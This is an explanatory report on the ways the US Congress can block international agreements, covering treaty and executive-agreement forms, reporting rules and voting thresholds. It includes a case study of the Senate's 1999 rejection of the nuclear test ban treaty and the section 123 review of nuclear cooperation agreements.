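# How the US Congress can block agreements to share sensitive technology or make concessions to rivals

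## How the United States makes international agreements and where Congress can block them

The US president negotiates agreements with foreign governments, and Congress, made up of a 100-member Senate and a 435-member House of Representatives, has several ways to block them. These powers matter most when an agreement is contentious at home, such as when a president wants to supply another state with technology that has military uses, like nuclear reactors or advanced computer chips, or to make a concession to a rival, like sanctions relief. Some of these agreements cannot take effect until Congress consents. Others take effect unless Congress objects in time, and many never come to a vote in Congress. The same rules would govern an AI pooling agreement, which no president has yet made. Under such an agreement, the United States and a rival, above all China, would jointly develop the most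 capable AI systems and share some of the models, chips, staff or money.

A veto point is a stage at which a person or group can stop an agreement or keep the government from carrying it out. The number of veto points depends heavily on the agreement's legal form, which the president usually chooses.

### The four forms

The Constitution describes only one way to make an international agreement. Under Article II, the president may make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". The 2022 protocols that let Finland and Sweden into NATO, the Western military alliance, are examples of Article II treaties.

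*Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes the steps before that vote. The treaty first goes to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, which can send it to the full Senate, with or without a recommendation, or do nothing. If the committee sends it, the majority leader, who heads the larger party in the Senate, makes the motion to take it up. Senators can then change the text, or attach reservations to their consent, by simple majority. Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) explains that the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting those conditions, and that the other country has to agree to any change in the text. A simple majority that dislikes a treaty can therefore block it by attaching a condition that the other country will refuse.

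Presidents have largely stopped submitting treaties to the Senate. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) estimates that Bill Clinton submitted about 23 a year, George W. Bush 12 and Barack Obama five. Donald Trump submitted five in total in his first three and a half years, and Joe Biden had submitted three by the end of 2022. As of August 2026, the newest entry in *Treaties*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's running list, was a legal-assistance treaty with the United Arab Emirates from January 2025. John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told a House committee that the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

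Executive agreements, which are binding international agreements made outside the treaty process, have largely replaced treaties. According to *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020), they make up well over 90 percent of the international agreements the United States has made since the late 1930s.

Most international agreements the United States makes are congressional-executive agreements, which an ordinary law, passed by both houses, authorises or approves. For example, the president negotiated the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada that replaced NAFTA, and Congress then passed an act approving it. Far more often, Congress has given its authority in advance, in a broadly worded statute, and the president can bind the country without returning to Congress for approval. State Department lawyers cite the Foreign Assistance Act of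 1961 more often than any other statute as express authority. The name "congressional-executive agreement" can therefore mislead, because Congress may have consented decades earlier with nothing like the present deal in mind.

Hathaway and colleagues sued the State Department to find out how solid this authority is. They obtained 5,689 of the memos that the department sends to Congress with the agreements it reports, covering 1989 to early 2017. About 44 percent of the memos cited a provision that expressly allows the president to conclude agreements. Another 32 percent cited a weaker basis, such as a power to give aid or run a joint programme. In 17 percent, the cited provisions gave no arguable authority, though most of those memos also cited the Constitution.

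A further 7 percent cited only the Constitution. These are sole executive agreements, which the president makes on his own constitutional authority. One was the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War, and the State Department relied on the same authority for the US-Ukraine reconstruction investment fund set up in 2025. By most accounts the power is narrow and covers matters such as recognising governments and settling financial claims. If Congress opposes a sole executive agreement and the president's own power over the subject is doubtful, Mulligan considers it unclear whether the courts would give the agreement effect.

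The last form is the political commitment, which is not binding in international law. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was largely a political commitment, and the State Department treated the memorandum that the United States and Iran signed in Islamabad in June 2026 as another. The executive branch maintains that it can make political commitments on practically any subject, and it needs no vote to make them. Bradley and colleagues collected more than three thousand political commitments and found that, even in this incomplete collection, they were beginning to outnumber binding agreements. Binding agreements are also becoming less common. The State Department's published series lists 102 executive agreements for 2016 and 62 for 2022.

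A large weakness of political commitments is that they do not change American law. If a statute forbids an export or imposes a sanction, the president can keep a promise to a foreign government to lift it only if laws Congress has already passed give him the power. Congress can add a review requirement to those laws, including a review of the promise itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)*, the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 (INARA) requires the president to submit an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme to Congress whether or not it is binding.

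No court has so far settled which agreements a president must send to the Senate as treaties. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, from the American Law Institute, describes the question as contested and as one that presidents and Congress have mostly settled between themselves. A president who expects opposition will tend to choose the form of agreement that is hardest to block, even though it is likely to last less long after he leaves office. Congress can limit this choice by law, and has in the past barred presidents from joining certain types of agreement without either the Senate's consent or a statute.

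### What Congress gets to know

Congress needs to know about an agreement to object to it. In 1969 it set up a subcommittee, which discovered that the executive branch had made military base and aid agreements without Congress's knowledge. In 1972 Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act, which required the secretary of state to send it every executive agreement within 60 days after the agreement entered into force, by which time it was already binding.

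A 2022 amendment, in effect since September 2023, goes much further. Each month the State Department must send the leaders of both houses and the two foreign affairs committees the text of everything the government signed in the previous month, along with the legal authority for it. The department must report again when an agreement enters into force. Months can pass between signing and entry into force, so Congress may learn of a deal while there is still time to legislate against it. The amendment also covers political commitments for the first time, if they are likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy or if the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of either committee asks for them in writing. The minority party can therefore request a commitment without the majority's support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements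 and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the ranking member of the Senate committee did so in April 2025 to seek the terms on which El Salvador was detaining people removed from the United States, and the State Department then handed over the diplomatic notes.

The amended act leaves a wide gap by exempting any political commitment that rests on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. One government lawyer told Bradley and colleagues that the Defense Department alone makes "many hundreds and hundreds" of nonbinding agreements a year.

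Compliance is also patchy. *International Commitments* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the first eighteen months under the new rules. In that time the State Department reported 311 agreements and commitments, 90 of them late. One agreement was concluded in early November 2024, but Congress did not hear of it until the end of March 2025. The department's statement of legal authority for every political commitment was the same general reference to the president's power to conduct diplomacy. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026), who once worked in the department's treaty office, counts 88 political commitments among the 311 and thinks that reporting has got worse since the audit period ended. The publisher of Lawfare, the legal magazine that ran his article, is suing the department for publishing agreements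 late or not at all, and in August 2026 a federal judge let the case go ahead.

Even perfect reporting would not stop an agreement, because Congress has to vote to block one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called the act "a basic notification and publication requirement" in its report on the 2022 amendment.

### Why a vote of Congress alone is no longer enough

For much of the twentieth century, Congress could use the legislative veto to block agreements. When it gave the executive branch a power, it often kept the right to cancel particular uses of that power by a resolution of one or both houses, which did not go to the president for signature. Under such a law, the president had to show Congress an agreement before making it, and a simple majority could block it.

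The Supreme Court ended this in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. The case concerned an immigration law that let either house of Congress overturn the attorney general's decision to allow a deportable foreigner to stay in the country. The Court held that this violated the separation of powers and the constitutional requirement that measures go to the president to be signed or vetoed before they can have the force of law. That year it also upheld lower-court rulings against other legislative vetoes, including ones that required both houses to agree.

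Congress responded in two ways. It deleted the legislative veto from many statutes on international agreements, which left the president with the power and no check on it, as Hathaway and colleagues describe. In other statutes, it replaced the legislative veto with a joint resolution of disapproval, which both houses must pass and the president can veto. The House of Representatives compiles these review laws in *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law*, which runs to about two hundred pages and includes entries on nuclear exports, arms sales and sanctions on Russia.

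Arms sales show how much power Congress lost through the change. Under a 1974 law, the two houses could block a sale by passing a resolution that the president could not veto. They nearly did so in 1981, when Ronald Reagan proposed to sell radar surveillance aircraft to Saudi Arabia. The House voted against the sale by 301 to 111, but the Senate resolution failed by 48 to 52. If three more senators had opposed the sale, Congress would have blocked it. In 1986 Congress rewrote the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Under that rule, the 48 opponents would have needed 19 more senators to override a veto.

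According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024), members of Congress have introduced 127 joint resolutions against arms sales, but Congress has never blocked a sale with one. It came closest with a 1985 resolution on arms for Jordan, which became law and led Reagan to postpone the sale. This record probably understates Congress's influence, since a president who expects strong opposition can shrink or drop a proposal before a vote.

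### Cloture and expedited procedure

A joint resolution also has to reach a vote, which can be difficult in the Senate. Senators can normally keep debating a measure until 60 of them vote for cloture, which ends debate, so 41 senators can keep most measures from coming to a vote by refusing. Before that stage, a committee can block a resolution by not acting on it.

Many review laws include an expedited procedure that forces a resolution out of committee and limits debate on it. Under a law on reorganising government agencies, whose procedures other acts have borrowed, a committee that has not reported the resolution after 75 days automatically loses control of it. Any member can then move to take up the resolution, and nobody may debate that motion. Debate on the resolution lasts at most ten hours, with no amendments, and the final vote follows immediately. As a result, 41 senators cannot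 stop a simple majority from getting a vote in the Senate.

These rules offer limited protection because they are internal to each house, which can change them or set them aside. On 8 January 2026, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to take a war powers resolution out of committee under an expedited procedure. Six days later, according to the legislative tracker Legilist, the Senate decided that the resolution did not qualify for that procedure. The vote was 50 to 50, and the vice president breaks ties in the Senate.

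### The arithmetic

The table assumes that every member votes. Absences lower the numbers a little: with 90 senators present, 31 can defeat a treaty.

| Type of agreement | Votes needed to block it | If Congress does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | 34 senators | It does not take effect |
| Agreement that needs an approving law | 218 representatives or 51 senators; 41 senators if there is no expedited procedure | It does not take effect |
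| Agreement under disapproval review, with expedited procedure | 218 representatives and 51 senators, then 290 and 67 to override a veto | It takes effect |
| Agreement with no review procedure | 218 representatives and 60 senators, then 290 and 67 to override a veto | It takes effect |

Under the treaty rule, 34 senators can defeat an agreement even if the other 66 and the whole House support it. Under disapproval review, 34 senators can save an agreement, because opponents are left with at most 66 votes, one short of the number needed to override a veto. In the House, 146 representatives can also block an override. Opponents must therefore win in both chambers, which in practice means persuading a large part of the president's own party to vote against him.

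Expedited procedure gives opponents of an agreement only limited help. Without it, 41 senators can filibuster a resolution of disapproval, so the president never has to veto it. Expedited procedure lets a majority force a public vote and make him use his veto, but 34 senators can still sustain that veto. When an agreement needs a law approving it, expedited procedure helps the president instead, because 41 senators can no longer filibuster the bill.

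### When nobody acts

These thresholds matter only when the Senate votes, and often it doesn't. If the Foreign Relations Committee ignores a treaty, the treaty stays with the committee from one Congress to the next, without effect. If the committee approves a treaty but the full Senate doesn't finish considering it before that Congress ends, the treaty returns to the committee, which has to approve it again. The committee's list shows no action since December 2023 on two maritime boundary treaties, with Cuba and Mexico, and none since December 2024 on a United Nations agreement about marine life in the high seas. No senator has had to vote against any of the three. Defeats on the Senate floor, like that of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, are unusual.

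If Congress does not act, whether an executive agreement or political commitment takes effect depends on the relevant statute. The Congressional Research Service (2023) calls some laws "report-and-wait" laws because they require the president to submit an agreement to Congress and then wait for a set period. Under some of these laws, the agreement takes effect at the end of that period unless Congress has enacted a joint resolution of disapproval. Most civil nuclear agreements take effect this way after a 90-day review. Under others, the agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. Where no review law applies, the agreement stands unless Congress passes an ordinary statute against it or withholds money it needs.

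Members of Congress often have good reason to avoid voting on a sensitive deal with a foreign power. They may dislike the deal but not want to defy a president of their own party, or support it but not want to tell their voters. Their reluctance to vote in effect helps the deal's opponents under the treaty rule, but helps the president under disapproval review.

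## The Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999

The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999. It is one of only 22 treaties the Senate has ever voted down on the floor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published in September 2026. It was also the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age, as *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999) noted the next day. For two years before the vote, one committee chairman had blocked the treaty by leaving it off his agenda.

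### What the treaty bans

Countries that join the treaty promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", and not to encourage or take part in anyone else's. Earlier agreements allowed some testing. In *A Closer Look*, a law review article on the Senate's vote, Kuchta (2001) traces them back to a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

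The 1996 treaty has no such allowance, but it doesn't define "explosion". The US government reads it as a "zero-yield" ban, which covers any test that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. To detect cheating, the treaty provides for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and, once it is in force, short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have all ratified it. According to NTI's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, a summary by a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, these are the countries that had nuclear research or power reactors in 1996. The United States is one of them, so 34 senators can keep the treaty from taking effect anywhere in the world. But the United States was only one of 18 named countries, including Russia and China, that had yet to ratify it when the Senate voted.

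### Two years in Senator Helms's committee

Bill Clinton was the first national leader to sign the treaty, on 24 September 1996, and he sent it to the Senate a year later. It went to the Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina. According to *What Went Wrong*, an account by the Arms Control Association, which campaigned for the treaty, Helms wrote to Clinton in January 1998 that he would not hold hearings on it until the president had submitted two unrelated agreements. These were the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and a set of protocols to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. Helms opposed both and wanted the Senate to have the chance to reject them.

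A committee chairman can hold a treaty this way because he decides which treaties get a hearing and a committee vote. The Senate sets no deadline for a committee to act on a treaty, and no expedited procedure forces one out of committee. The full Senate can remove a treaty from a committee, but the majority leader, Trent Lott of Mississippi, controlled the schedule and left the test ban treaty with Helms.

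The hold also carried little political risk. In a June 1999 poll, 82 percent of Americans wanted the Senate to approve the treaty (Kimball, 1999, *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*), but no senator had to go on record against it while it stayed in committee.

Clinton could not easily meet Helms's condition. His staff planned to submit the ABM protocols after the Russian parliament ratified START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, but the parliament kept delaying ratification. Because of the hold, supporters and opponents of the test ban expected no vote, so neither did much to inform senators about it. The White House focused on expanding NATO, then on Clinton's impeachment, and then on the war over Kosovo.

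### The offer of a quick vote

On 20 July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter calling for hearings and asking the committee to report the treaty in time for a conference of its signatories that autumn. Helms replied to Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, who led the Democrats' campaign, and suggested that Dorgan help him get the ABM and Kyoto agreements submitted to the Senate.

Much of the Senate's daily business goes ahead only by unanimous consent, so any senator can hold it up by objecting. In early September Dorgan threatened to stand on the floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business until the treaty moved forward. Later that month Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on Helms's committee, and other Democrats agreed with the White House to introduce a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000.

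The treaty's supporters did not know that its opponents had been counting votes. Since the spring, Jon Kyl of Arizona and a few colleagues had been canvassing fellow Republicans in private, avoiding anyone who might reveal the effort. They prepared thick briefing books and brought in critics of the treaty such as James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary. According to Kyl, by 14 September he had the 34 votes needed to block the treaty, and at the end of the month he had 42.

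On 29 September Lott, who had learned of the planned resolution, abruptly offered ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. Democrats bargained for more time and on 1 October accepted his final terms of 14 hours of debate and a vote as early as 12 October. The Armed Services Committee would hold three hearings, and Helms's committee ended up holding one. The treaty would come to the floor without a committee report.

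The terms also limited Democrats to one amendment. In 1997 the administration had won Senate approval for the Chemical Weapons Convention by negotiating almost two dozen conditions with sceptical Republicans. With one amendment and less than two weeks, it could not negotiate a similar package for the test ban treaty.

White House staff advised the Democrats to refuse a vote because they thought there was too little time to win over Republicans. But senators who had spent the summer demanding a vote would have looked foolish turning one down. They also expected that without a vote in 1999, the treaty would wait until mid-2001 or later. Biden asked whether, if the treaty was going to die, it should die "with no one knowing who shot you", and some senators thought that even a defeat would give them an issue for the 2000 election.

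### The attempts to postpone

With all 100 senators taking part, the treaty needed 67 votes, including at least 22 from the 55 Republicans. By 5 October senators of both parties were telling Clinton that he would not get enough votes. Pete Domenici of New Mexico, a Republican who later voted no, urged him to shelve the treaty rather than have it rejected.

Most senators now wanted to avoid the vote they had just scheduled. John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, collected 62 signatures, 24 of them from Republicans, on a letter asking to leave the decision to the next Congress. On 11 October, Clinton asked in writing for a postponement.

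Sixty-two senators could not delay the vote. The Senate had scheduled it by unanimous consent and needed unanimous consent to change it, so any one senator could block the change. Kimball names five Republicans who opposed a delay: Helms, Kyl, Paul Coverdell, James Inhofe and Robert Smith of New Hampshire. After consulting the treaty's opponents, Lott asked Clinton to promise in writing that he would not seek a vote again during his presidency. Clinton refused. His national security adviser, Sandy Berger, said the president could not tell the world that the country was "out of the non-proliferation business during an election year". On 12 October Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, offered a softer promise not to reschedule the vote unless the international situation changed unexpectedly. This almost produced a deal, but the hardliners rejected it.

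Democrats had one more way to stop the vote on the treaty. On 13 October the Senate had put the treaty aside to pass a farm spending bill, and it needed a simple majority to return to it. If five of the 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay had joined the 45 Democrats, the motion to return would have tied and failed. The U.S. Department of State's *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) reported that day that the motion had passed 55 to 45, along strict party lines. Even the Republicans who favoured the treaty voted to proceed, knowing that the treaty would lose. Warner explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their leader, and a vote against Lott's motion would have challenged his control of the schedule.

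That evening 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, so it did not get even a simple majority. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, the longest-serving Democrat, answered "present" in protest at the hurried procedure. He still counted as present, so the treaty needed 67 votes and fell 19 short. The roll call in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999) lists only four Republicans in favour: John Chafee of Rhode Island, James Jeffords of Vermont, Gordon Smith of Oregon and Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania. All the Democrats except Byrd voted for the treaty.

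### The arguments over the treaty

Much of the debate was about whether America could keep its own nuclear weapons reliable without testing them. Since the country stopped testing in 1992, the government had relied on a "stockpile stewardship" programme, which cost about $4.5 billion a year. It combined computer simulations, laser experiments and tests of warhead parts without a nuclear explosion. Opponents doubted that this would work indefinitely, and six Republican former defence secretaries signed a letter saying that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline.

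The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories gave the treaty's opponents their strongest evidence. They had backed the programme as a substitute for testing in February 1998, but were more guarded when they testified to the Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore called the programme "an excellent bet" but "not a sure thing", and parts of it would not be finished until the mid-2000s. Opponents quoted the testimony on the Senate floor the following day.

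That same day the directors wrote a letter to clarify their position, saying they were "confident" that a fully supported programme would work and noting that the president could withdraw from the treaty if it did not. By evening Warner, Domenici and two other Republicans whom supporters had been counting on, Richard Lugar of Indiana and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska, had announced that they opposed the treaty.

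The directors may not have changed their minds. Few scientists would guarantee that a machine will work forever without a full test. The Arms Control Association adds that the laboratories had a financial reason to stress how much work remained, because Congress set their budgets each year.

Lott and Kyl also cited a 1987 Livermore report, saying that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that in three quarters of those cases the problem was discovered only through testing. The Arms Control Association responded with a 1996 study by the three laboratories of about 830 defects found in stockpile weapons between 1958 and 1993. Nuclear tests had uncovered fewer than 1 percent of them, and only one of the 387 tests since 1970 had revealed a flaw caused by ageing.

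The later figures are good evidence that inspectors find nearly all defects by taking warheads apart. They provide little evidence about whether a repair will work without a test, which was the other half of Lott's claim. Here the treaty's supporters relied on the physicist Richard Garwin, who told Helms's committee that parts remade to the original specifications would be "as good as the day they were first made". His argument holds for copies of tested designs, but not for new or heavily modified warheads, which some opponents wanted the United States to remain free to build.

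Kyl also argued that a ban would prevent the United States from making its warheads safer. The military had considered this when the government extended the testing moratorium. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, reviewed a plan for 15 more tests over four years to add safety features to three types of warhead, but the Defense Department, the navy and the air force rejected the upgrades as a poor use of money.

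Both sides accepted that the monitoring network could miss very small explosions, but they disagreed about whether such explosions would matter. Paul Robinson, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, told the committee that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it conducted no explosions, however small, while other countries tested up to the limit of detection. Supporters replied that the United States, which had carried out more than half of all nuclear explosions, was too far ahead for this to be a serious risk. They also expected the monitoring stations to improve American intelligence, because some would be in countries that the United States could not otherwise reach. The dispute was difficult to settle because the treaty banned explosions of any size, and no network can confirm that a country has conducted none.

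Spring (2011) later restated the opponents' case in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He added that the treaty does not define an explosion, so other countries might not accept the American reading of it. Daryl Kimball, the director of the Arms Control Association, maintains in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five officially recognised nuclear powers accept the American reading.

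The ban also has no end date, so a senator voting for it had to be confident about the laboratories, the monitoring and the country's military needs for decades ahead. The treaty does let a country leave if its "supreme national interest" requires it, and Clinton had promised to consider using that clause if the arsenal could no longer be relied on without testing. American negotiators had at one stage wanted further concessions, such as a way out after ten years and permission for some very small tests. Either might have reassured Republicans and made it easier to win the 67 Senate votes needed for approval, but other governments objected fiercely, and the administration gave up both to get a treaty they would sign.

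The two sides also disagreed about how other countries would respond. Kyl thought the treaty might spread nuclear weapons, because allies who doubted the reliability of American warheads could decide to build their own. Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, warned on the last day of debate that rejection could set off a "nuclear chain reaction" of testing abroad.

### Why the treaty lost

Lott said afterwards that the vote was about "the substance of the treaty". Clinton put it down to "politics, pure and simple".

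A fair amount of evidence supported Lott. In *Senate Republicans' Finest Hour*, Kagan (1999) praised the vote as responsible and courageous. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* points to the moderates who opposed the treaty, among them Lugar, Domenici and Olympia Snowe of Maine. Lugar is the strongest example, because he had long supported arms control and had co-written the law that paid to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. But he regretted the "abrupt and truncated" way the Senate was deciding, and said that many senators knew little about the treaty. Kyl had his 34 votes three weeks before the first hearing. The arguments were decades old, so some of the treaty's opponents may well have thought them through, but it is harder to believe that all 51 had.

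The strongest evidence of partisanship is the procedural vote of 13 October, in which 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay voted against one. A senior Republican aide later said that the party's base wanted to see Republicans "spiking the ball on something that belonged to Bill Clinton". Lott had his own reasons to go along with this, since conservatives had attacked him for voting for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Kimball's suggestion that the result may have had more to do with the Lewinsky scandal than with nuclear testing is probably too strong. In 1998, after the scandal broke, the same Republican majority approved the expansion of NATO, another of Clinton's priorities, and in 1999, 24 Republicans did at least sign a letter to spare him this defeat.

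Both sides agree that the White House prepared badly. Clinton had appointed a coordinator to win votes for NATO expansion but not for the test ban, and his staff did not find out about Kyl's canvass. By the time Clinton began to campaign in October, 42 Republicans had already pledged to vote no, which left only 13 when he needed 22 Republican votes. A serious effort in 1998 might have reached some senators before Kyl did, but Helms's hold on the treaty gave the White House little reason to make one.

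Opposition on the merits was probably enough to deny the treaty the 67 votes it needed. Party discipline and poor preparation better explain why the Senate voted at all, when most senators would have preferred to leave the treaty pending. Rejection differed little from delay in legal terms, because the Senate could still approve the treaty later. Domenici made this point in a press release after the vote, saying "Treaties never die". The rejection mattered more abroad, where allied governments that had urged the Senate to approve the treaty were openly dismayed.

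### Nuclear testing since the vote

The day after the vote, Clinton promised that the United States would continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. Congress first imposed the moratorium in 1992, for nine months, and no president has broken it since. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee when that Congress ended, and it is still there. The committee can send it to the floor again at any time without a new submission from the president.

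No president has come close to getting a second vote. George W. Bush opposed ratification but kept the moratorium on testing. Nagan and Slemmens record that in 2007 his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, confirmed that he would not ask for the Senate's consent. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he then put his effort into New START, an arms reduction treaty with Russia, and Republicans gained six Senate seats in 2010. In 2011 Spring urged senators to ask for the treaty to be sent back to the president, which would have ended the Senate's consideration of it, but they left it in committee. Donald Trump's first administration declined to seek ratification, and Joe Biden supported the treaty without pressing for a vote.

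The rejection did less damage than the treaty's supporters had expected. At a press conference the morning after the vote, which the Arms Control Association published as *Damage Assessment*, speakers warned that Russia and China might resume testing and that India and Pakistan would probably refuse to sign. India and Pakistan have never signed, but North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017. The United States has so far obtained much of what it wanted from the treaty, an end to most nuclear testing, without the Senate's consent.

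The lack of inspections under the treaty became important in early 2026, when the United States accused China of having carried out a very small nuclear test in June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. Seismic data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association. If the treaty were in force, other members could ask for an inspection of the site. Opponents can cite the episode as proof that small tests are hard to detect, while supporters can argue that the Senate gave up a way to investigate such tests when it rejected the treaty in 1999.

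The US government has meanwhile been trying to improve detection on its own. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to help it recognise low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" explosion (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). In such a test, a country muffles the shock by setting off the device in a large underground space.

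As of September 2026, 188 countries had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it before it can take effect were not among them: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Egypt, Iran and Israel. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

The moratorium also looks less secure now. In October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused Russia and China of testing in secret. Both deny it, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department would carry out any test, quickly denied that one was planned. Eleven months later, the Council on Foreign Relations found that the United States had not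 resumed testing and that Trump had not repeated the announcement.

In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry said Russia was still observing its voluntary moratorium and called Trump's order a direct threat to the worldwide pause in testing, according to the state broadcaster RT's *Захарова* (2026). On 15 November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said nuclear testing could resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then respond with "adequate measures", according to Москва 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

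## Nuclear cooperation agreements under section 123: the rules, and the agreements with China, India and Russia

A nuclear export agreement usually takes effect if Congress does nothing, whereas the Senate held up the test ban treaty for two years by not acting on it. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act gives Congress about 90 days to object, and the president can go ahead unless Congress enacts a law against the agreement in that time. The United States agreed in this way to share reactor technology with two nuclear-armed rivals, China and Russia. The agreement with China is the closest precedent for sharing a sensitive technology with a rival. Congress let it through in 1985, but the United States did not use it until 1998.

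### What a 123 agreement permits

The United States must have a 123 agreement with a country before American companies can sell it reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel. The agreement sets the terms of trade but does not commit anyone to sell anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2016) explains that each export still needs its own authorisation, usually a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Department of Energy separately authorises transfers of technical knowledge.

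Some of this technology can help a country build weapons. Enrichment plants, which make uranium fuel for reactors, can also make uranium for bombs, and reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used fuel. Section 123 therefore sets nine conditions. Among other things, the other country must promise not to use American exports for weapons or any military purpose. It must also promise to get American consent before passing them to a third country or enriching or reprocessing American material. A country without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards (inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA) at all its nuclear facilities.

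That last condition does not apply to the five countries that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which include China and Russia but not India.

### The review, step by step

The State Department first writes a Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, which explains how the agreement meets the conditions. It adds a classified annex after consulting the director of national intelligence. The president must also determine in writing that the agreement will promote American security and will not pose an "unreasonable risk" to it.

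In 2008 some members of Congress complained that the statement on Russia omitted information about Russian nuclear trade with Iran. At their request, GAO examined how the State Department had written it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Civilian Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2011), GAO recommended giving the intelligence agencies and the NRC adequate time to review such statements.

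The law sets two review periods, according to the text reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Atomic Energy Act Provisions on Nuclear Non-Proliferation*. The president first consults the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee for at least 30 days. He then submits the agreement to Congress for 60 days, during which both committees are supposed to hold hearings and recommend approval or disapproval. An agreement that covers only very small reactors skips the 60-day period and instead goes to the two committees for another 30 days.

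In practice presidents send everything on the first day, with their approval attached, and the two periods run back to back. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation Agreement with Russia* points out that this may defeat the purpose of the consultation, because the president has already decided.

The law counts the 90 days as "days of continuous session". Every day counts, including weekends, unless either house is on a break of more than three days. The count continues over a holiday if both houses hold pro forma sessions, brief sittings at which they normally do no business, at least every fourth day. The count ends when a Congress ends, which happens every two years. The executive branch interprets the law to mean that the full 90 days then start again in the next Congress, and the Congressional Research Service thought both houses would probably agree.

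This way of counting prevents an agreement from taking effect while Congress is away. It also lets the leaders of either house change when an agreement takes effect by changing the recess schedule.

On the first of the 60 days, the leaders of the House committee and the leaders of both parties in the Senate, or members they designate, must introduce a joint resolution on the agreement, even if they oppose it. A committee that has not reported the resolution after 45 days is discharged from considering it. The Senate then follows the usual expedited procedure, which allows at most ten hours of debate and no amendments.

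The Congressional Research Service found several gaps in these rules when it applied them to the Russian agreement. The House counts only the days it meets toward the 45 days, so in 2008 its committee could have kept the resolution until about 14 October, five days after the review might have ended. The law also sets no rules for debate in the House, so a resolution reaches the House floor only through the Rules Committee or some other special arrangement.

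The Senate's leaders can introduce a resolution of approval, which has no legal effect on an ordinary agreement. Once the Foreign Relations Committee no longer has that resolution, the committee can probably hold any resolution of disapproval indefinitely. Senators introduced resolutions of approval for the Russian agreement in 2008 and 2010.

Opponents also have very little time. A resolution of disapproval has to become law by day 90, and the president can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to veto it. Congress therefore has to send it to him with at least 11 days left, and earlier if it hopes to override a veto. If opponents wait for the automatic resolution and the committee does not act on it, the resolution leaves the committee on about day 76, assuming Congress takes no break, and has to reach the president by about day 79. A member can gain a month by introducing a separate resolution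 at the start.

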